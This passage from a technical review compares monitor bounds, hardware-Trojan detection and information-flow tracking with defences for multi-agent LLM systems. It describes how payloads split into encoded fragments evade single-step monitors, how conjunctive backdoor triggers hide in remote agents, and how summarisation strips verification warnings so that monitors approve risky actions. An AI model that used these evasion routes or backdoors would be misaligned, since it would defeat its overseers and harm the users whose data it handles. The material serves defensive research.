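The theory measures prediction error in bits, and predicting a fair coin flip has an error of one bit. If half of all runs are attacks, every monitor has an error of one bit before it reads anything. A monitor that can decode the fragments perfectly reduces this to zero, so the fragments contain one bit of usable information for that monitor. They contain none for a monitor that can't decode them or find any other clue. Decoding adds no information in the classical sense, but it makes information usable that wasn't before.

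A detector can therefore fail for two reasons. If the distance is close to 0, no detector can succeed with that view, and the defender needs a different one. If the distance is large but the detector can't use the evidence, better methods or more knowledge may help.

One of Hu and Wang's results suggests that the undecoded fragments contained more usable evidence than the table implies. The language model in their test also labeled 76% of the attacks and 34% of the harmless runs as suspicious. By the bound, this gap of 42 percentage points means a distance of at least 0.42 in the joint view. That lower limit is approximate, because with 50 runs of each kind the measured gap has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The model did better than chance, though a false positive rate of 34% is far too high for blocking. It was much worse at working out what the fragments concealed.

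Showing a monitor more material can even distract it. Pramod and colleagues cite 2026 work by Arike and others, who found that monitors often do better when they see less. They also cite Hills and others, who studied an agent that spread a hidden task over many code changes. Monitors that merely received more of the history missed the task, but one that tracked accumulating suspicion caught it.

### How far the experiments support the theory

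The bound is proved, but the tests show only that particular detectors failed. They can't establish that the fragments were indistinguishable from harmless messages. In one of Hu and Wang's testbeds, a simple statistical monitor had an AUROC of 0.60 on the most ordinary-looking fragments, so some local evidence probably remained.

In a test with payloads split into two, three or five pieces, the monitor of single steps had a puzzling AUROC of 0.000. Taken at face value, this means that every attack scored lower than every harmless case. The monitor was therefore useless as built, but reversing its scores would have separated the two groups perfectly.

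Hu and Wang also built a monitor that didn't need the encoding family. They trained it only on harmless runs and gave it the combined text. Its average AUROC was 0.874, which is good for ranking cases but not for blocking them, because it caught only a quarter of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

This result also does not show that the combined view was necessary. Each fragment in that test contained a readable piece of program code, and a detector that looked for code in one fragment at a time scored a perfect 1.000. The combined view scored lower than this detector, though higher than a general statistical check of each fragment.

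The monitor relied heavily on signs of code. Removing its measure of how much the text resembled code lowered its average AUROC to 0.465. The strict version of the monitor scored 0.406 on a harmful instruction in ordinary language, compared with 0.956 on code. Both figures come from a single pair of examples, so 0.406 is at best a rough indication. But the failure makes sense, because an instruction to a person or an agent has no program structure to recognise.

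Evidence from other attacks is more encouraging for detection in ordinary language. Pramod and colleagues studied users who split a harmful task into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests to one agent. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.95. In these attacks, though, the agent eventually does something visibly harmful, such as sending stolen passwords to an outsider, and the monitor can read the conversation that led to it. A language model also simulated the agent and its tools, so real traffic might be harder to judge.

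Timing was a weakness even there. The researchers counted an alarm as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the attacker achieved their goal. That window had a median length of ten messages, and every monitor did poorly at raising its first alarm within it. An alarm raised after passwords have been stolen may help an investigator, but it can't prevent the theft.

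### What the bound implies for a split trigger

In Arif and colleagues' attack, the key in the user's request and the text in the remote agent's template each look harmless on their own. Even so, the bound comes close to implying that the key is detectable.

Suppose the key occurs in every attack and in one harmless request out of 10,000. The total variation distance between the two kinds of request is then at least 0.9999, and a filter that searched for the key would catch essentially every attack with very few false alarms. An attacker who wants to avoid accidental activations must choose a key that honest users rarely type, and any such key makes the distance large. Guard models miss the key because the defender doesn't know which phrase matters, even though it is possible to detect the key from the request alone.

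Finding a key is valuable because an operator who has traced one incident to a particular phrase can use a simple search to find other requests that contain it. The search would miss paraphrases, and it would not detect a second backdoor with a different key.

The bound is much more restrictive for a client who studies the remote agent's replies. If the agent behaves exactly like an honest one until the key arrives, its ordinary replies have the same distribution as an honest agent's, so the distance is 0 however many replies the client collects. If the template misfires in 3% of runs without the key and the replies are otherwise normal, the distance is at most 0.03 for one reply. It could reach 0.95 for 100 independent replies if each misfire is unmistakable.

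On the compromised agent's server, one prompt contains both the key and the template, and neither needs decoding. But Hu and Wang's successful monitor worked by recognising a malicious program, and this prompt never contains one. A reviewer would have to predict how the model will respond to two ordinary pieces of text. Hu and Wang's experiments therefore support looking beyond single messages, but they provide no evidence that viewing the parts together would expose a split trigger in natural language.

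### What it implies for chips

A chip designer may be able to see the whole circuit from the start. In Muralidhar and colleagues' threat model, the defender's netlist covers the final circuit, including the purchased cores. The bound on single parts does not limit a defender who can examine the whole circuit, even if each wire looks ordinary.

Reading the circuit is the hard part. Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025) describe a recovered netlist in *HAL* as hundreds of thousands of gates without hierarchy, which engineers call a "sea of gates". Their open-source software groups gates back into registers, each holding a value such as an encryption key, and maps the flow of data between them. In their example, the map of an encryption circuit shows a connection that shouldn't exist, from the key register to the encrypted output. It belongs to a Trojan that leaks the key when a certain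 input arrives. The connection was in the netlist from the start but became visible only after the software had organised the gates. An engineer still has to examine it by hand to confirm what it does.

*From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on recovering and understanding circuits. The review found many algorithms for separate steps but no complete automatic process, partly because the output of one method often doesn't suit the next. Human experts still have to interpret the results. The final step, working out what the recovered circuit is for, has had very little research. The field's results are also hard to check, because only 30 of the papers had published tools or data, and the reviewers could reproduce the main results for just seven.

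Even so, the chip reviewer has an advantage over a monitor that inspects encoded fragments. Working out what a group of gates does takes time, but the reviewer doesn't need to know any secret the attacker holds.

This advantage disappears when the reviewer has only one of two colluding cores. In Karri's camera example, the malicious timer sends an extra signal to the bus controller. If honest timers often have a similar output, the malicious timer's netlist may look the same as an honest one, and the bound then applies to any review of the timer alone. A reviewer with both netlists would not have this problem. But a buyer with only black-box knowledge, as in *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification*, has to judge the cores by their behaviour, and a Trojan that stays dormant during testing may not change that behaviour.

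## Following information between parts

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still know what an attacker would want. With information-flow tracking, the defender labels that target, such as an encryption key, and checks whether it can reach a place where it doesn't belong. If the key can reach a status light, the chip has a problem, whatever condition triggers the leak.

Labels can also protect something from outside influence. For example, a processor's next instruction should depend only on certain registers, so a path to it from an unrelated counter is suspicious.

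### Labels on wires

A tracking tool gives every wire in the design a second bit, called a taint label. A label of 1 means the tracked data may have affected the wire's value. Extra logic at each gate computes the output's label from the inputs, and each flip-flop passes its label on to the next clock cycle. The tool reports a violation if a label of 1 reaches a forbidden output.

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, define exactly what the labels should detect. Let *P* be the public inputs, *S* the secret ones and *f* the circuit's output. No information flows from the secret to the output if

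*f*(*P*, *S*) = *f*(*P*, *S*′) for all *P*, *S* and *S*′

In other words, changing the secret alone never changes the output. An engineer can check this by comparing two copies of the circuit that receive the same public inputs but different secrets. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) compares two runs to look for Trojans without a golden reference. Taint labels need only one copy of the circuit and catch every real flow in the runs they cover, but they sometimes report a flow that doesn't exist.

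### What happens at one AND gate

Suppose wire *a* carries a secret key bit, wire *b* carries public data, and a gate outputs *a* AND *b*. Let *A* and *B* be the labels on the two wires, so *A* = 1 and *B* = 0. The simplest rule labels the output if either input has a label:

output label = *A* OR *B*

This rule ignores the values on the wires. When *b* is 0, the output is 0 whatever the key bit is, so it reveals nothing about the key. The precise rule takes this into account:

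output label = (*A* AND *B*) OR (*A* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *B*)

| Value of *b* | Output | Label under the simple rule | Label under the precise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | same as *a* | 1 | 1 |

Suppose *b* is a Trojan's trigger wire and the gate's output leads to a status light. In an ordinary simulation the trigger is 0, so the precise rule correctly shows no leak on that run. Like logic testing, simulation with precise labels therefore catches the leak only if a test activates the trigger. A tool that analyses the design for every possible value of *b* avoids this problem. The simple rule would raise an alarm even in the ordinary simulation, but it would also do so at every harmless gate that blocks the key.

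Even the precise rule can cause false alarms, because it considers one gate at a time. Fan and colleagues give an example in which one wire carries *c* AND *d*, another carries (NOT *c*) AND *d*, and both feed into another AND gate. The two wires can never both be 1, so the output is always 0. But if *c* has a label and *d* is 1, both wires have labels, and so does the output.

Precise tracking also requires more computation. On a processor design with about 136,000 cells, the precise tracker CellIFT made the design 5.81 times as large and the simulation 144 times slower. Fan and colleagues start with simple rules and add precision only where those rules cause a false alarm. Across the processors they tested, this cut the typical slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times, with no more false alarms than CellIFT. They were looking for timing leaks, but a Trojan search would benefit from the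 same speedup.

### Finding a Trojan from its leak

*Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* uses test-generation software to check where information can flow in a chip. Factories normally use this software to find inputs that would reveal a wire stuck at 0 or 1. The researchers use it to model those two faults on a wire that carries one bit of the key. If the software can find inputs that make both faults visible at some register or output, the key bit can reach that point. Because the software finds the inputs, the engineer doesn't have to guess the trigger.

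An encryption key is supposed to affect the encrypted output, so the engineer has to distinguish legitimate paths from malicious ones. A register that can receive the key but doesn't feed the encrypted output is suspicious because it plays no part in the encryption. If the Trojan leaks the key through the encrypted output itself, the engineer looks for a path much shorter than the normal encryption path. In one infected AES circuit, a key bit could reach 42 points, and the analysis classified 16 of them as malicious.

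The method found all 18 Trojans in the test, 12 that leaked secrets and six that interfered with protected values. Fourteen of them had triggers, including counters and sequences of particular inputs. After finding a forbidden flow, the researchers could work backwards to the condition that enabled it. No analysis took much longer than six minutes.

This is strong evidence that an engineer can find a Trojan without first guessing its trigger. But the researchers chose benchmarks whose Trojans break a flow rule, so 18 out of 18 isn't a general detection rate. They also give no false alarm rate for clean designs. Only two of the Trojans leaked the key through the encrypted output, so the path-length rule has had little testing.

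The engineer needs the netlist but does not need to understand it in detail. They must also decide which information to protect and where that information may go. This is easy for an encryption key but harder for a processor, which has many registers an attacker might want to change. The software may also stop before it finishes analyzing a path that crosses many registers.

Earlier gate-level tracking had more trouble with these cases. It couldn't distinguish a key leaking through the encrypted output from normal encryption. It could also fail in designs with test wiring, which links flip-flops in a long chain. A label on one flip-flop can spread to the whole chain, a problem called "taint explosion", and the labels then no longer distinguish one flip-flop from another.

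*Qihe* (2026) describes a newer tool that tracks labels through a chip's source code without running it. The tool found 15 of 19 information leaks in Trust-Hub designs. The four it missed were implicit flows, in which the secret affects a decision but is never copied. For example, a line of code that turns on a light if a key bit is 1 reveals the bit without copying it. In a netlist, that decision is made of gates, so a gate-level tool can follow it. The evaluation gives no false alarm rate for the leak detector.

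### Paths between IP cores

Information flow tracking is well suited to Trojans split between IP cores if it covers the connections between the cores. *Inter-IP Malicious Modification Detection through Static Information Flow Tracking*, by Liu, Arias and colleagues, presents If-Tracker, a tool that extracts a map of the data flow from a system-on-chip's source code, generates security rules, and checks every possible path between cores for violations.

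In Karri's camera example, a malicious timer signals a malicious bus controller to cut off the video. A check of the combined design could reveal the path from the timer to the logic that disconnects the bus, even if the engineer didn't know what triggers the timer's signal.

The rule would have to be quite specific, because the timer legitimately signals the bus controller at the end of each period. A rule that banned all influence from the timer would flag normal operation, and one that allowed any message between the two cores would miss the Trojan.

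### Labels on messages between agents

Information-flow control is much older than language models. *DelegateGuard* (2026) traces it from Denning's classic lattice model, which defines which classes of data may flow where, through labels for multi-party systems, to recent work on agents. An agent version labels messages instead of the wires labeled in hardware, and the outputs it forbids are actions such as sending an email.

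Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, describe a system of this kind for groups of agents. Its standard set has seven labels. Two mark protected data (sensitive information and login credentials), and four mark risky actions (sending data outside, running code, using special privileges, and destructive writes). The seventh marks attempts to override the instructions of a planner, router or tool policy. SafeFlow works in five steps:

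1. It labels the user's request with the help of a language model, a keyword matcher and information about the tools.
2. It draws a graph of the subtasks and copies labels along every delegation, message, rewrite and summary. Reading a file adds the file's labels, and using a tool adds labels for what the tool can do.
3. For each subtask, a language model gathers the relevant evidence from earlier steps into a fixed form.
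4. Low-risk or reversible actions go ahead, but SafeFlow holds back irreversible ones, such as sending a message outside or deleting data.
5. Fixed rules check the whole graph. SafeFlow releases a held action only if the task needs it, its target is authorised and no forbidden path leads to it.

Suppose a user asks the system to read a configuration file, extract a login token and email it to an outside address. One agent reads the file, another rewrites its contents and a third drafts the email. Each step could be part of a legitimate task. But the credential label stays attached to the text, so the final check traces the outgoing email back to a credential and blocks the email.

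The language model can suggest labels and point to evidence, but it can't remove a label or approve an action. Once the labels and evidence are fixed, the same graph always gets the same verdict, but the earlier steps can vary between runs because a language model performs them.

### How many attacks SafeFlow stopped

Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful workflows, 110 from each of four benchmarks. On average, 69.3% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, compared with 12.7% with SafeFlow and 27.5% with the best of three other defences. The comparison somewhat favours SafeFlow, because the other three read only prompts and pending actions and did not use the available record of messages between agents.

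Further tests suggest that carrying labels between agents is important to the defence. When only three of the seven labels could cross from one agent to another, attack success rose to 22.8%. In a separate comparison, attack success was 25.4% when the evidence-gathering step could use only local information and 12.4% when it could use all the earlier steps.

SafeFlow's false positive rate ranged from 4.6% to 7.2% across the benchmarks. At those rates, a company running 10,000 harmless tasks a day would have 460 to 720 of them wrongly stopped. The undefended system's rate was 0.8% to 2.2% by the same measure, so SafeFlow accounts for most but not all of these errors.

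The defence added an average of 3.7 language-model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. Dai and colleagues don't give separate figures for harmless workflows, which would be nearly all the traffic in most companies.

Some of the remaining failures came from incomplete records. If the log doesn't connect the step that read a secret with the step that sent it, SafeFlow's rules treat them as unrelated. If the first step misses a sensitive item, SafeFlow has no label to follow. Missing information about who may receive something causes SafeFlow to hold back legitimate messages. When the researchers adapted the attacks to SafeFlow, the attacks' average success rate rose to 22.7%.

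The four benchmarks covered malicious instructions hidden in content, jailbroken tool use, risky code and harmful web tasks, but none contained a conjunctive backdoor. In many of the benchmark cases, including the login-token example, the harmful aim is explicit in the user's request, whereas the request in Arif and colleagues' attack contains only an innocent-looking key.

SafeFlow might still stop some conjunctive backdoors. Suppose the key causes a compromised account agent to email the traveller's details to a stranger, using a tool that SafeFlow monitors. The path from the account data to the outgoing email exists no matter which words activated the backdoor, so the defender doesn't need to find the key. Tracking has the same advantage on chips, but nobody has measured it on this kind of attack.

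SafeFlow would probably do nothing against the harmless marker in Arif and colleagues' experiments, because printing it moved no protected data and was not an irreversible action.

### Checking a plan before the agents start

SafeFlow makes its final decision after most of the work is done. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) check the plan before any agent begins. They study business requests that an orchestrator splits into three ordinary-looking subtasks that together break company policy.

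The defence uses a language model to read the whole plan and judge whether it violates a specific clause of the policy. It also applies four taint rules that flag dangerous combinations of steps, such as retrieving far more data than the task needs and later sending data to an outside service.

The verifier flagged all ten confirmed attacks, but this result is partly circular. A plan had to meet five conditions to count as a confirmed attack, and one was that this same verifier had labeled it unsafe, so the verifier could not have missed any.

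A separate scoring model rated the plans in all 14 tested scenarios as likely violations, and the verifier was uncertain about four of them. If all 14 were real violations, the verifier caught 71%. That figure may understate its detection rate, because the scoring model also wrongly flagged 36% of the policy-compliant versions of the same requests.

The taint rules are a more independent check because the definition did not use them. They fired on nine of the ten confirmed attacks. But they search for keywords, and Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that the rules miss some ways of sending data out.

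Neither part of the defence flagged any of the eight harmless plans. The researchers designed ten harmless requests, but the orchestrator failed to produce a plan for two. With so few plans, zero false alarms is still consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 31%. The verifier also passed the five compliant plans that the scoring model had wrongly flagged, which is encouraging, though that sample is small too.

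Ahad and colleagues propose rejecting a plan automatically when the verifier's confidence is above 0.85 and sending less certain cases to a person. The verifier's confidence is above 0.85 for only four of the ten confirmed attacks, so the defence would depend on human reviewers for the other six, at least with this small verifier model.

A plan check would help little against a conjunctive backdoor. The plan to look up a traveller's loyalty points is the same whether or not the account agent has a malicious template. The harmful step appears only after the agent has started and is not in the plan.

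### How summaries drop a warning

Tracking works only if the label survives each hand-off. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (July 2026), Hu, who also co-wrote the proof about monitors with a local view, studied labels that are just a few words in the text. Hu tested notes that said an action was authorised but marked the claim "unverified".

Removing the "unverified" wording made some safety monitors approve more risky actions, although the action and the claim of authorisation were the same. Approval rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Other monitors approved most of the risky actions even with that wording.

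Ordinary processing often removed the warning, even without an attacker. Models lost the unverified status in 10% to 13% of outputs when summarising the notes, and in 36% to 90% when compressing them for long-term memory. After the full chain of summarising and memory compression, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of risky actions, compared with 0% to 5% when the warning was intact.

Even with the warning, however, the monitors distinguished poorly between safe and risky requests, rejecting 47% to 100% of the safe ones as well. Once they lost it, they rejected almost no requests of either kind.

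A better summariser helped only a little. It kept some wording about the authorisation's status in 98% of cases, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. In typical outputs, the summary stated the authorisation as a fact and put the warning in a separate sentence at the end. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models but made Llama-3.1-8B refuse nearly all safe requests, even verified ones.

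Hu concludes that software should store a claim's verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so no model has to preserve it in prose. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a similar framework in five-stage pipelines. Each claim travelled with a separate record of its source, evidence and support status. This preserved the claims' meaning better than passing text alone and reduced unsupported additions.

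SafeFlow also keeps its labels outside the text and copies them whenever an agent rewrites or summarises it. In one test, 98.3% of the final risky actions still carried the original label for sensitive data or credentials.

Copying every label is reliable but, like the simple rule for the AND gate, imprecise, because an agent's output keeps the label even if the agent ignored the labelled input. On a chip, an engineer can replace the simple rule with a precise one. Language models have no such rule, and deleting a sentence and running the model again gives only a rough estimate of that sentence's influence. In a long workflow, most messages may end up labelled, much like the flip-flops in a taint explosion.

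### What a third party's agent hides

A chip designer with the netlist can follow a label into a purchased core, through its gates and out again, but a client can follow one only to the edge of a remote agent. The client can't track the label through the agent's hidden template, its internal messages or any tools the agent calls on its own server. Dai and colleagues state that SafeFlow protects only components that report their actions through its monitored channel and can't observe the rest.

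Suppose the client sends a traveller's account number to a remote account agent, which needs it to look up loyalty points. If the agent's server then passes the number to a stranger, the client's graph doesn't show this. The graph records that the data went to an authorised agent and that a normal reply came back.

The client can still treat every remote agent as an outside destination, send it as little data as possible and label everything it returns as untrusted. If a compromised agent then sends a reply meant to make another agent delete files, a monitored tool can block the deletion. These precautions don't stop the remote agent from misusing data it legitimately received.

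Asking the remote agent for its own provenance records doesn't solve the problem either. A digital signature shows who made a claim but not whether it is true. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) found that a system which checks every authorisation can reject invalid proofs, but a compromised signer can still supply a false claim that satisfies the policy.

Many operators would have to build even basic controls themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found that three of four popular agent frameworks include no confinement (limits on what an agent can do if someone takes control of its model), and the fourth includes only partial confinement. It also found no single standard that closes the gap.

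A backdoored agent can do harm without sending information across a labelled boundary. If it steers a traveller to a slightly worse hotel, for example, it leaks no secret, and the recommendation reaches the person who is supposed to receive it. More labels wouldn't help much, because the information flow is legitimate and only the content is wrong.

### Whether information-flow tracking carries over

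Information-flow tracking *transfers in altered form*. It is one of the few methods that can stop a split backdoor without finding either half of the trigger, because it follows the data the payload needs or the action the payload takes. On a chip, exact rules for each gate can guarantee that the tool catches every flow in the cases it covers. An agent pipeline loses this guarantee because a language model assigns some of the data labels and the rules for copying them are coarse.

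Tracking information between parts is most useful when the harmful act must pass through a tool the client controls, such as a payment service or an outgoing mail server. It cannot follow data inside a remote agent, and it does not protect against a payload that only changes what an agent recommends.
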